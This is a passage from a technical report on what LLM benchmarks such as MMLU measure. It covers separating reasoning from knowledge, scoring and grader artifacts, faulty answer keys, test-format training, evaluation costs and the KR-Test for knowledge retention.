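How much of a score comes from reasoning also depends on the model. QwQ gained 10.5 points from reasoning in law and 19.7 in philosophy, although the average gains in those subjects were small. Legal questions often require applying a rule to a case, so a model that reasons well might gain more on them. QwQ's overall gain was 7.9 points, while Qwen 32B, a related model of the same size, gained 1.5. Part of the difference may be because QwQ is at a disadvantage when it has to answer directly. It scored 77.7%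 that way, compared with 79.5% for Qwen 32B.

A small net gain can also hide large changes in both directions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, thinking corrected wrong answers on 15.9% of all questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on 10.4%. Some of these changes are probably chance, because a model that gives two options similar probabilities may choose differently on a second try.

### Supplying documents

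Another approach is to supply the facts and see which errors disappear. Lyu, Duan and colleagues did this in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) to show that document retrieval helps even on tests known for reasoning. They collected 639 million documents from filtered web pages, textbooks, academic papers and other sources, and split them into 256-word passages. For each question, a search program found the passages closest to it in meaning and added up to ten of them to the prompt.

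Their headline gains for Llama 3.1 8B, 10% on MMLU and 33% on MMLU-Pro, are relative to the starting score. The gains in percentage points are smaller:

| Benchmark | Without documents | With documents | Gain in points | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 75.3% | 6.4 | 21% |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.8% | 53.1% | 13.3 | 22% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9% | 55.9% | 9.0 | 17% |

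The documents removed about the same share of the model's errors on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU. The relative gain was much larger on MMLU-Pro because the model had far more errors to correct there, so it is not good evidence that MMLU-Pro depends much more on facts. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gained 7.6 points on MMLU-Pro, or 18% fewer errors. Its gain in points was smaller, as expected if a larger model already recalls more of the facts.

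The result for MATH shows that documents supply more than facts. Competition problems need few facts about the world, so the passages probably helped by showing relevant theorems or similar problems with their solutions. Some of the gain on MMLU's science questions may have the same source. A gain from documents therefore may not come entirely from fixing errors caused by facts that were missing or that the model failed to recall. Nor can it be used to separate those two causes, since a passage helps in either case.

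Passages that repeat the test questions could also inflate the gain. Lyu and colleagues removed paragraphs that overlapped heavily with a question, but a paraphrase could get through that filter. In a separate test with Google Search, they removed any paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question, and MMLU accuracy fell from 73.1% to 70.5%.

On the other hand, the search program often misses useful passages. The researchers estimated how much better a perfect search could do by choosing, from 100 retrieved passages, the three that most raised the probability of the correct answer. With those passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.1% on MMLU-Pro. That score probably overstates how much supplying missing facts would help, because the researchers used the answer key to select passages, which could favor ones that merely mention the right option.

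### Sorting the questions

A more direct method is to judge whether each question needs reasoning. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, did this for 11 sets of biomedical questions and concluded that only 32.8% of the questions require multi-step reasoning.

An earlier version of the study, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), describes the method in more detail. The researchers trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on a medical benchmark to predict whether experts had labeled each question "knowledge" or "reasoning". A typical knowledge question asks which element causes blind staggers, a livestock disease. A typical reasoning question describes a mechanic with contracted pupils and wheezing who became short of breath while repairing a plowing tractor, and asks for the best treatment.

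On 100 test questions, the classifier matched the original labels 81% of the time. A medical expert agreed with them only 79% of the time, so the categories are unclear. A program that used only the number of words in the question reached 72%. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognize long questions, although long questions often need more reasoning because they describe patients.

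The shares vary so much between benchmarks that the overall figure says little about any one of them:

| Questions | Labeled as reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPQA, medical questions | 3.8% |
| PubMedQA, questions about research findings | 4.2% |
| MedMCQA, Indian medical entrance exams | 8.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 11.7% |
| MedQA, US medical licensing questions | 65.4% |
| MedBullets, clinical cases | 97.7% |

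The 32.8% figure pools all 12,609 questions, so MedMCQA, which supplies a third of them, lowers it. Giving each of the 11 sets equal weight would raise it to about 41%. The very low figure for GPQA's graduate-level questions is hard to believe and could result from the classifier's apparent bias toward long questions.

Errors in the labels matter most where one category is rare. Thapa and colleagues had an expert label 100 questions from the other benchmarks, half of which the classifier had labeled as reasoning and half as knowledge. The expert agreed with the classifier on 85%. If 15% of the labels in each category were wrong for every benchmark, the share of reasoning questions in the health and biology parts of MMLU-Pro would be 0.117 × 0.85 + 0.883 × 0.15, or about 23%, twice the reported 11.7%. The overall share would rise less, from 32.8% to about 38%.

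A lower error rate may be possible. *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, also uses automatic labels to mark questions as testing understanding or reasoning. Reviewers checked 858 of the labels and found 8.4% clearly wrong.

Even perfect labels would describe only the question, not how a particular model answers it. A doctor might reason from the mechanic's symptoms to pesticide poisoning and then to its treatment. A model that has seen many similar cases could go directly from the description to the treatment, which would be closer to recall.

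### Looking inside the model

Some researchers have tried to avoid these judgments by examining a model's internal activity. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared internal signals across 24 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro but not MMLU. The study can't settle whether MMLU-Pro mainly tests reasoning, because the researchers assigned the benchmark to the reasoning group in advance, based on its design.

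The signals the researchers measured in all 24 benchmarks didn't separate the knowledge group from the reasoning group either. One of these signals was sparsity, the share of activations close to zero, in the model's early layers. It differed between benchmarks but not significantly between the two groups, and it depended heavily on how the prompts ended. Other signals looked more promising, but the researchers used them to compare the groups on only four benchmarks, none of them MMLU-Pro.

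Their accuracy results are more useful here. Prompting 16 models to reason step by step raised the average score on the reasoning benchmarks for 14 of them, but on the knowledge benchmarks for only nine. The effect on the knowledge benchmarks may be unclear because they all either supplied answer options or asked for a yes or no, and a model needs less help with recall when the right answer is in front of it. That would reconcile this result with the evidence that thinking helps recall. It could also explain why thinking helped so little with history and politics in Yang and colleagues' MMLU results.

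Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, instead damaged a model and observed which benchmark scores fell. They used a language model to help write 2,000 test questions for each of ten abilities, including recall of facts and several kinds of reasoning. For each ability, they found the roughly 1% of parameters in certain layers that mattered most for its questions, and set them to zero. They then divided each benchmark's loss of accuracy by how far the undamaged model had scored above chance.

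The study's ten benchmarks did not include MMLU. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depended more on the parameters for factual recall than on those for working with quantities, which raises doubts about how well the method separates abilities. GSM8K may need more stored knowledge than people assume, or the parameters may serve several abilities at once.

### Where the methods disagree

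The methods give mostly consistent results for biology and medicine, suggesting that these questions test knowledge more than reasoning. Thinking raised the 15 models' scores in these subjects by an average of half a point, and the classifier labeled most of the health and biology questions in MMLU-Pro as knowledge questions. The documents raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy most, by 8.1 points, on the MMLU group that includes much of the medicine.

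The two measures differ more on the sciences as a whole. The gain from thinking suggests that mathematics, physics and chemistry depend on reasoning far more than the humanities do. Yet documents raised Llama's accuracy by 6.6 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions and by 5.9 points on its humanities questions. Both results can be right, because a physics problem may require both a formula that the model can't recall and the steps to apply it. A method that sorts each question into one of two categories can't represent a question that needs both.

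Whether MMLU-Pro is classed as testing mainly reasoning or knowledge depends on the method. Wang, Wang and colleagues classed the whole benchmark as mainly reasoning, while Thapa and colleagues' classifier labeled 88% of its health and biology questions as knowledge. Both could be right, since those two subjects make up only about an eighth of the benchmark, but a single label for the whole benchmark would mislead anyone interested in health or biology.

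None of these methods yields a reliable percentage for how much of MMLU needs reasoning. For Llama models with 8 billion parameters, thinking added 5.4 points in one study and documents added 6.4 in another. One can't add these gains or treat them as the shares of errors due to reasoning and missing facts, because the studies started from different scores, 60.3% and 68.9%, and the same question might benefit from either kind of help.

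A better test would give one model the same questions with neither thinking nor documents, with thinking only, with documents only, and with both. Errors that only thinking corrects would probably be failures of reasoning, and errors that only documents correct would probably involve missing facts. If either one alone corrects an error, the model had most likely stored the fact but failed to recall it. Questions that need both would require a missing fact and several steps of reasoning, and existing methods have the most trouble classifying these.

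## Do the distortions cancel when two models are compared?

People mostly use benchmark scores to choose between models, and a test doesn't have to count stored facts correctly to do that. A bathroom scale that adds two kilos still shows which of two people is heavier. Let k be the score that a model would get on a perfect test, and b the amount by which its real score differs from that. The gap between two models' scores is then

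(k₁ − k₂) + (b₁ − b₂).

If the test has the same bias for every model, b₁ − b₂ is zero and the gap between the two scores is correct. Even if the biases differ, the model that knows more still scores higher unless the bias favors the other model by more than the difference in knowledge.

This defence has worked in image recognition. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) cites older research in that field, where small changes in the test data often altered models' accuracy but left their ranking largely intact. At the time, researchers usually trained all the models for a benchmark on the same training set. Developers of language models choose their own data and training methods, so there is less reason to expect the same bias in every model.

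### Three ways to run MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, written by the company that ran the ranking, traces the difference to the testing software. Three programs were in common use. All of them gave the model much the same prompt, but they read the answer differently:

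- The original program, from the creators of MMLU, compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.
- Stanford's program, HELM, had the model generate its answer. If the most likely next token was anything other than the right letter, the answer was wrong.
- The Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
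|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The prompts also differed slightly, but this probably mattered little, since the original program and HELM gave similar scores. Scoring whole answers made the big difference, and it affected the models unequally. LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower on the Harness than on the original program, Falcon-40B scored 3.1 points lower, and GPT-NeoX-20B scored 7.1 points higher. As a result, Falcon-40B ranked above LLaMA-65B on the Harness but below it on the original program.

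This is probably because letter scoring depends on whether a model can match the right option to its letter, while the length and wording of the options affect whole-answer scoring. GPT-NeoX-20B scored close to chance on letters, so it may have been unable to match options to letters even when it had stored the relevant facts. Hugging Face later switched to a version of the Harness that matched the original program.

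Standard software has not removed the problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested an open model, listed in the records as Qwen3-14B, in four set-ups with the same parameters. Three gave MMLU scores between 75.2% and 77.2%, and the fourth gave 21.1%, which is below chance. The fourth formatted the question as a chat and compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of the reply, where the model did not reliably put its answer. The size of the effect depended on the model, so adding a fixed number of points to every score would not correct for it.

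Published scores can have the same problem, because developers choose how to test their own models. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) says several developers used non-standard prompts, which made their MMLU scores hard to compare, and cites Google's figures for Gemini Ultra as an example.

### The order of the options

Even when every model takes the test in the same way, some may favour a particular letter or position. To measure the effect on rankings, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, made small changes to MMLU and retested 11 models. They reordered the options, replaced the letters with rare symbols, or changed the scoring method. Some of these changes moved models by as many as eight places in the rankings.

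In one experiment, researchers shuffled the answer options in three subjects, after checking that no option referred to another by its position. Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third place to ninth. Llama-2-13B-chat gained 6 points and rose from ninth to fifth, passing the version without chat training. Most pairs of models kept their order, however. The three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, so chance could explain some of the smaller shifts.

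These biases partly cancel within a test, because a model that favours answer A gains on questions where A is right and loses on the others. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, give an example from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult tasks that mostly test reasoning. Two versions of Mistral 7B with different final training differed by only 17 right answers out of 5,761. On 250 questions about humorous changes to names, they differed by only four. But one version was about 30 percentage points ahead when the right answer was A, and the other was about 35 points ahead when it was C.

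Two models with similar totals can still have different biases. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each of 1,348 models gained or lost on BBH because of which answers happened to be correct. Removing this effect moved two models that were 14 right answers apart hundreds of places in opposite directions. With so many models, though, a few points can cover hundreds of places. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one either, because questions whose answer is "yes" may differ in content from those whose answer is "no".

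In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, Luo and colleagues found that results depended more on which option was correct when they scored letters than when they scored the options' text. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes cloze scoring, a form of likelihood scoring in which the model sees each option without the others, so their order cannot matter.

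Judging options separately also has drawbacks. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that 78 of 1,140 sampled MMLU questions had an option such as "all of the above", which makes no sense alone. In that study, models rated each option from 0 to 100, and ties for the highest rating were common. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B could be anywhere between 47% and 68%, depending on the tie-breaking rule. Cloze scoring should largely avoid ties, because it compares probabilities, which are seldom exactly equal.

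### Exact match and better graders

Exact match rejects right answers that differ in wording from the key, as Roberts and colleagues found for T5. These rejections would not affect rankings if every system lost the same share of its right answers. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, using 12 systems and 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two of the researchers judged every answer without knowing which system had produced it, and a third person settled disagreements.

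Ten of the systems searched Wikipedia. The other two were the same closed-book OpenAI model, InstructGPT, tested with and without solved examples. These are the results for four of the 12, including a comparison in which InstructGPT itself graded the answers:

| System | Exact match | Human graders | InstructGPT as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 67.8% |
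| DPR, which searches Wikipedia | 45.9% | 58.8% | 55.1% |
| EMDR², which searches Wikipedia | 53.2% | 73.1% | 68.4% |

InstructGPT without examples ranked last by a wide margin under exact match, but human graders placed it well above DPR. Without examples of short answers, the model tended to write full sentences, which exact match marks wrong. Giving the model 64 examples raised its exact-match score by 21.3 points, but its score from human graders by only 4.4. Its parameters did not change, so the larger gain mostly reflects a change in how it phrased its answers.

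Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. For all 12 systems, the rankings by exact match and by human graders had a τ of only 0.23. For the ten that searched Wikipedia, τ is about 0.65, calculated from the published scores. The bias was therefore much more similar among systems that answered in a similar style, but not identical.

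A more flexible grader can introduce the opposite bias. When InstructGPT graded the answers, the version without examples scored 9 points higher than the version with them, but when people graded them, it scored 4 points lower. Long answers often contained unsupported extra statements, and InstructGPT accepted 30 such answers that people had rejected, while GPT-4 accepted nine. Better graders have reduced this error, but the choice of format still matters, since Chandak and colleagues' more recent answer matching also changed how models ranked.

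The correction also varies between studies, so one can't add a standard number of points to an old exact-match score. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that human grading raised one Wikipedia-searching system from 59.2% to 68.9% on Natural Questions, a gain of 9.7 points. Kamalloo and colleagues found gains of 13 to 22 points for their ten systems of this type.

### Wrong answers in MMLU's key

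Two models compared on MMLU answer the same faulty questions, but the faults may not affect both scores equally. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, based on 14 experts' checks of 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects. Some have a wrong answer in the key, and others have no right option, several right options, or missing information. One econometrics question, for example, refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions checked had an error.

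Whether the faults cancel depends on how models answer these questions. Let a be a model's accuracy on the sound questions and f the share of faulty ones that the key marks as correct. Then

score = 0.935a + 0.065f.

If f is the same for two models, the faults only shrink the gap between their scores by 6.5%. But suppose both models get 93% of the sound questions right, and f is 20% for one and 60% for the other. Their scores will then differ by 2.6 points. Leading models in mid-2024 were separated by less than that, so a difference in f could easily have decided their order. With about 14,000 questions, random error in a score of 86% is only about 0.3 points, so the usual margin of error is too small to account for a 2.6-point gap.

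A model could have a high f because it memorised the answer key. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and they suggest memorisation as a possible cause. But a model can also answer an unclear question correctly without having seen it before.

The researchers show large changes in rank after removing the faulty questions, but these changes need careful interpretation. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place to joint first, but the first ranking covered dozens of models and the second only ten. Among those ten, it had originally been eighth. Only 43 sound virology questions remained, and the best and worst of the ten models were just three right answers apart. The errors clearly matter for this subject, but the corrected sample is too small to show which model knows the most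 virology.

### Training that teaches the test format

Developers can raise a model's score without using any of the test's questions by training it on other questions in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating, since users want models that can answer questions. Some developers began to describe such methods openly in late 2023. The makers of StableLM 2, for example, rewrote part of its pretraining text to look more like questions and answers.

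The researchers compared 56 base models, meaning models that had not had separate training as chat assistants, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023 and fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the amount at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the chance rate. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at the same amount of computation.

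On MMLU, newer models led older ones by 7.3 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same 100,000 or so multiple-choice questions, taken from the training sets of other benchmarks. In the 2025 version of their study, the lead fell to 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero, because the older models gained much more from the fine-tuning.

One might suspect that fine-tuning simply hides real differences, but three further experiments support the idea that the newer models had learned the format:

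- Fine-tuning only the older models gave them an 8.6-point lead over their original versions, similar to the lead of the newer models. Giving both groups further training on the same data reduced it to 0.6 points.
- On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead under cloze scoring. One appeared when the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, and it went away after the same preparation.
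- On MMLU itself, the lead also disappeared under cloze scoring, with no fine-tuning at all.

The last result is especially useful here because only the format of the questions changed, not the facts they tested. It suggests that, for the same amount of training computation, newer models were better at lettered questions rather than more knowledgeable. This fits with Li's finding that MMLU scores have risen at a fixed model size while accuracy on obscure facts has barely changed. Newer models may still know more than older ones, because many were trained with far more computation. The study also ends in 2024, so it provides little evidence about today's leading models.

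The preparation also changed comparisons between individual models. Before it, every model in the Pythia family scored near chance on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5 looked far better. Afterwards, both families scored about as well as Llama 2 for the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, across the 56 models, MMLU ranks shifted by 4.8 places on average and by 16 at most.

### Preparing every model in the same way

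If unequal preparation distorts comparisons, testers could prepare all the models themselves. Zhang and colleagues did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's training questions before testing it. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Natural Questions had been an outlier, but its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

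Closer agreement doesn't necessarily make Natural Questions a better measure of stored facts. Lewis and colleagues showed that about a third of its test questions have a paraphrase in the training set, so the preparation can teach a model some of the answers. After preparation, a single factor that rises with pretraining computation explained 86% of the variation in scores across all the benchmarks, up from 70% before. The new rankings may therefore reflect a model's general quality more than its knowledge of facts. Unlike the original scores, they also don't show how a model performs as released.

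There is also a theoretical case for equal preparation. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, it leads to an outcome in which models rank by their underlying quality and no developer can gain by changing its strategy alone. In practice, testers still have to choose the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on different sets of mathematics examples, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the set.

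Wang and Heckel's alternative uses the benchmark's own questions. They first train the model on one solved example, then on the remaining questions without the answer key, rewarding answers that match the majority of the model's own attempts. After this training, most of the gap between a base mathematics model and versions with extra reasoning training disappeared. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead, so equal preparation does not remove every difference. The method has a weakness for factual questions, because rewarding the majority answer would also reinforce a mistake the model usually makes.

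### When fine-tuning lowers a score

Fine-tuning for another purpose can have the opposite effect and make a model look as if it has forgotten facts. In August 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, and retested it on several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of answer | Before | After |
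|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Multiple choice | 58.14% | 59.43% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | Multiple choice | 71.54% | 72.20% |
| MMLU, other subjects | Multiple choice | 64.82% | 65.51% |
| TriviaQA | Written, exact match | 65.03% | 43.95% |
| PopQA | Written, exact match | 19.30% | 11.60% |

Judging by TriviaQA and PopQA, the model seems to have lost between a third and two fifths of what it knew, but its MMLU score improved slightly. Those benchmarks contain different questions, so Chen and colleagues also tested the same TriviaQA facts with both written answers and multiple choice. Exact match on the written answers fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The model also ranked the first token of the right answer highest almost as often as before.

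They then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards. In 77.3% of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. The medical training examples each gave the right option followed by an explanation, and the model tended to add explanations to trivia answers too. When shown four examples of short answers, it answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly again.

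This is strong evidence that fine-tuning had not erased most of these facts. In many cases the model still recalled the fact, because it gave the right answer and then kept writing. PopQA's original rule, which accepts any response containing the right answer, would have marked some of these responses correct. But a minority of the 300 answers were actually wrong, and a correct choice among options can be a guess, so some facts may have become harder to recall or been erased.

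The effect can be far larger. The same kind of fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's exact match on TriviaQA from 30.57% to 1.04%, while its accuracy on the non-medical part of MMLU rose slightly. Likewise, a low score after developers try to remove knowledge from a model does not by itself show that the knowledge is gone.

### Which comparisons are safer

Comparisons are safest between models of the same family that differ only in size, have had the same training after pretraining, and are tested with the same questions, prompt, scoring and grader. In Hugging Face's results, the four LLaMA models ranked in order of size under all three programs, but the gaps between them depended on the program. The 65-billion-parameter model led the smallest by 28.5 points under the original program and by 14.6 under the Harness. A correct ranking therefore doesn't show how many more facts the larger model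 has stored.

The distortions may not cancel even between models of the same family if their training after pretraining differed. When Chen and colleagues compared a model with a fine-tuned copy of it, using the same questions and grader, the written scores were still badly misleading. A new version may also refuse to answer more often, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on Li's test. A tester can check for both problems by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong.

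Comparisons between different developers' models need more caution. A lead of a few points on MMLU could come from training on multiple-choice questions, faulty test items or a bias toward certain answer letters. The lead is more convincing if it also appears under cloze scoring and when the models write out their answers and a good grader marks them. If the ranking changes with the format, the results don't establish which model has stored more facts.

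Scores that developers publish from their own set-ups are the least safe to compare, especially when the gap between them is small. An exact copy of LLaMA-65B tested with the 2023 Harness would have scored almost 15 points below the original's published score.

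## What repeated testing during training costs, and what cheaper tests measure

Developers test a model many times during training. They compare the scores of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved part-way through, to decide which data to use, when to stop, and whether something has gone wrong. Zibakhsh and colleagues object that question-answering benchmarks mix knowledge with retrieval, decoding and reasoning, and are too expensive to run often. They add that many benchmarks need a model to follow instructions, which it may be unable to do early in fine-tuning. They designed a cheaper test, the KR-Test, to avoid these problems.

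The complaint about cost is right for some kinds of training and wrong for others, as a rough calculation shows.

### The cost of one MMLU run

As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. Assume that each of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test prompts, with its five solved examples, is 700 tokens long. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one run then takes

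14,000 × 700 × 2 × 7 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Pretraining the same model on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, so a hundred MMLU runs would add less than 0.01% to the total. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes only 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. One MMLU run takes about a third as many operations as the fine-tuning, and testing ten checkpoints would take more than three times as many.

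Model size cancels out of this comparison. The compute for a test run, as a fraction of training compute, is the number of test tokens divided by three times the number of training tokens, so small research models trained on little text fall between the two extremes. For example, in *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia and saved 110 checkpoints for each pass through its 3.6 billion tokens. Running all of MMLU on every checkpoint would have added about 10% to the training compute. They also used a set of 65 million questions generated from Wikipedia, but cut it to about 70,000 to keep the compute manageable.

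These estimates are probably high for MMLU. Most of the 700 tokens are solved examples, which are the same for every question in a subject. Software that processes them once and reuses the result could cut the computation for a run severalfold.

### Written answers, thinking and graders

The calculation assumes that the tester compares only the probabilities of the answer letters. A GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would then finish the run in about 12 minutes. Written answers take longer because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt together but must generate its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory again, although one read can serve several questions at once.

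Thinking adds far more tokens. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) ran 20 model configurations on 120 competition mathematics problems, with each configuration attempting each problem 80 times. This took 7,445 GPU-hours and 2.96 billion tokens, or about 140 seconds and 15,000 tokens per attempt. Average time per attempt ranged from 18 seconds to more than 5 minutes across configurations. At the overall average, one pass through MMLU would take about 540 GPU-hours. MMLU questions need less thinking than competition problems, but even a tenth of that time would be hundreds of times longer than 12 minutes.

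If a second model grades the answers, it also has to process each question, reference answer and response, and it may generate reasoning before deciding. WikiProfile, which tests storage and recall separately, uses such a grader. A full run, with thinking both on and off, takes 344,000 responses per model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* puts the cost of a full profile of one frontier model at about $500, and suggests reducing it by dropping the multiple-choice tasks, which are four of the ten, or taking fewer samples. Dropping those tasks and halving the samples would leave 30% of the responses, which would cost about $150 if the price falls in proportion.

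Large collections of benchmarks are even more expensive to run. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) says that testing a single model on Stanford's HELM collection could take more than 4,000 GPU-hours, not counting repeated testing during training. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) says that repeated testing can cost tens of thousands of dollars when benchmarks are large or need long reasoning.

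The number of questions is not always a good guide to how much computation a benchmark requires. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) compared it with the number of tokens that models processed for each benchmark in three HELM collections. The correlation was 0.83 for the subjects in MMLU, whose questions all have the same format, but only 0.33 and 0.14 for the two collections that mix different kinds of task.

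### How the KR-Test works

The KR ("knowledge retention") test measures whether a model has learned the facts in a particular body of text during fine-tuning. Developers usually monitor fine-tuning with perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text in general. Perplexity averages over all tokens, and few of them carry facts, so it can improve just because the model has picked up the style of the text.

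A strong language model makes the test by splitting the training text into self-contained passages and writing several items for each. Each item has a context sentence, a true continuation and a false one. The false continuation should match the true one in length, grammar and style, and differ only in a fact. The context sets the topic without giving away the answer.

In one item, the context says that the fungus *Geopyxis carbonaria* was first reported from Turkey in 2010. The true continuation says that its North American range extends north to Alaska, and the false one says that it extends only to the southern United States.

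The model being tested generates nothing. If c is the context, x is a continuation made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and m is the number of tokens in the shorter continuation, the score is

S(x) = log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log p(xₘ | c, x₁ … xₘ₋₁).

The model passes the item if S is higher for the true continuation than for the false one.

Each item takes two short passes through the model. If these total 80 tokens, 1,000 items use 80,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of an MMLU run. The test uses fewer tokens because its prompts are short and developers can choose how many items to run. Likelihood scoring doesn't explain the difference, since MMLU's original method doesn't generate text either. That method also works on models that can't follow instructions, so the complaint that benchmarks require this ability applies mainly to those with written answers. The strong model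 also has to write the items, but only once for each body of text.

### What the checks on the KR-Test show

Zibakhsh and colleagues made a version of the test from WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles. To check the answer key, they gave GPT-4o mini the source paragraph for each item and asked it to choose the continuation that agreed with it, which it did correctly 99.56% of the time. This is good evidence that the key matches the source, but it doesn't show how easily a model could choose correctly without the source.

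They addressed this second point by testing pretrained models before fine-tuning, and report that these models scored near chance. This is puzzling because Llama's pretraining text almost certainly included Wikipedia, and some items need very little knowledge. One item's false continuation says that starlings mainly eat fish such as salmon and mackerel. Other items are much harder. One requires knowing whether a male starling can have up to 25 or 35 types of song, and another requires knowing how an Old Norse name is spelled. If a pretrained model does little better than chance on such a mixture, the test may be missing some of what the model has stored.

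The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on WikiText2 for 5,000 steps with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small sets of added ones. The model scored higher on the KR-Test when the added parameters were in its feed-forward layers than when the same number were in its attention layers. Some earlier research had also linked feed-forward layers to facts. Zibakhsh and colleagues don't claim that their result holds for other models. In a second comparison, Llama-3.1-8B started and finished with higher scores than Llama-3.2-1B, as one would expect if larger models store more.

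These results show that the test detects differences in training, but not that it can distinguish knowing a fact from remembering the text that stated it. The items come from the same passages the model trained on and may use similar wording. A model that has memorized a sentence will tend to prefer it to an altered copy. Allen-Zhu and Li's first model could recite biographies but answered few questions about them. A model like that could still do well on the KR-Test.

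### Stopping at the shorter length

Zibakhsh and colleagues' scoring formula compares continuations only up to the end of the shorter one, so that length doesn't determine the result. But this can cut off the words that make a statement true or false.

This affects the paper's own example. Both statements about the fungus start with the same eight words, so the terms for those words cancel. The true statement then ends "north to Alaska." and the false one "only to the southern United States." If every word and full stop is one token, the true statement has 12 tokens, so the comparison stops after "only to the southern" in the false one. The true statement's score therefore includes how hard "Alaska" is to predict, while the false statement's score leaves out "United States".

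The cutoff can also remove a false detail altogether. Suppose the true continuation is "The museum opened in Leeds." and the false one is "The museum opened in the city of York." The comparison covers only six tokens, so the false continuation is cut off after "the city", before "York" appears. The result then depends on whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Leeds." than to "the city", the start of an ordinary phrase. Keeping the continuations similar in length makes such cases less common, but sentences with the same number of words can still have different numbers of tokens, especially if they contain unusual names. Averaging the log-probability over each whole continuation would include the deciding words, though it can introduce other biases.

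### Preference and recall

Even with a perfect formula, a pass would show only that the model gives one statement a higher probability than another. Suppose it gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.02, "York" 0.01 and "London" 0.60. It passes the item but will answer "London" when asked where the museum opened. Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The KR-Test measures recognition with two options, so a model that has stored a share s of the facts and guesses at random on the rest would score 0.5 + 0.5s. A score of 70% would mean that it had stored 40% of the facts, or fewer if it could rule out some false statements by common sense.

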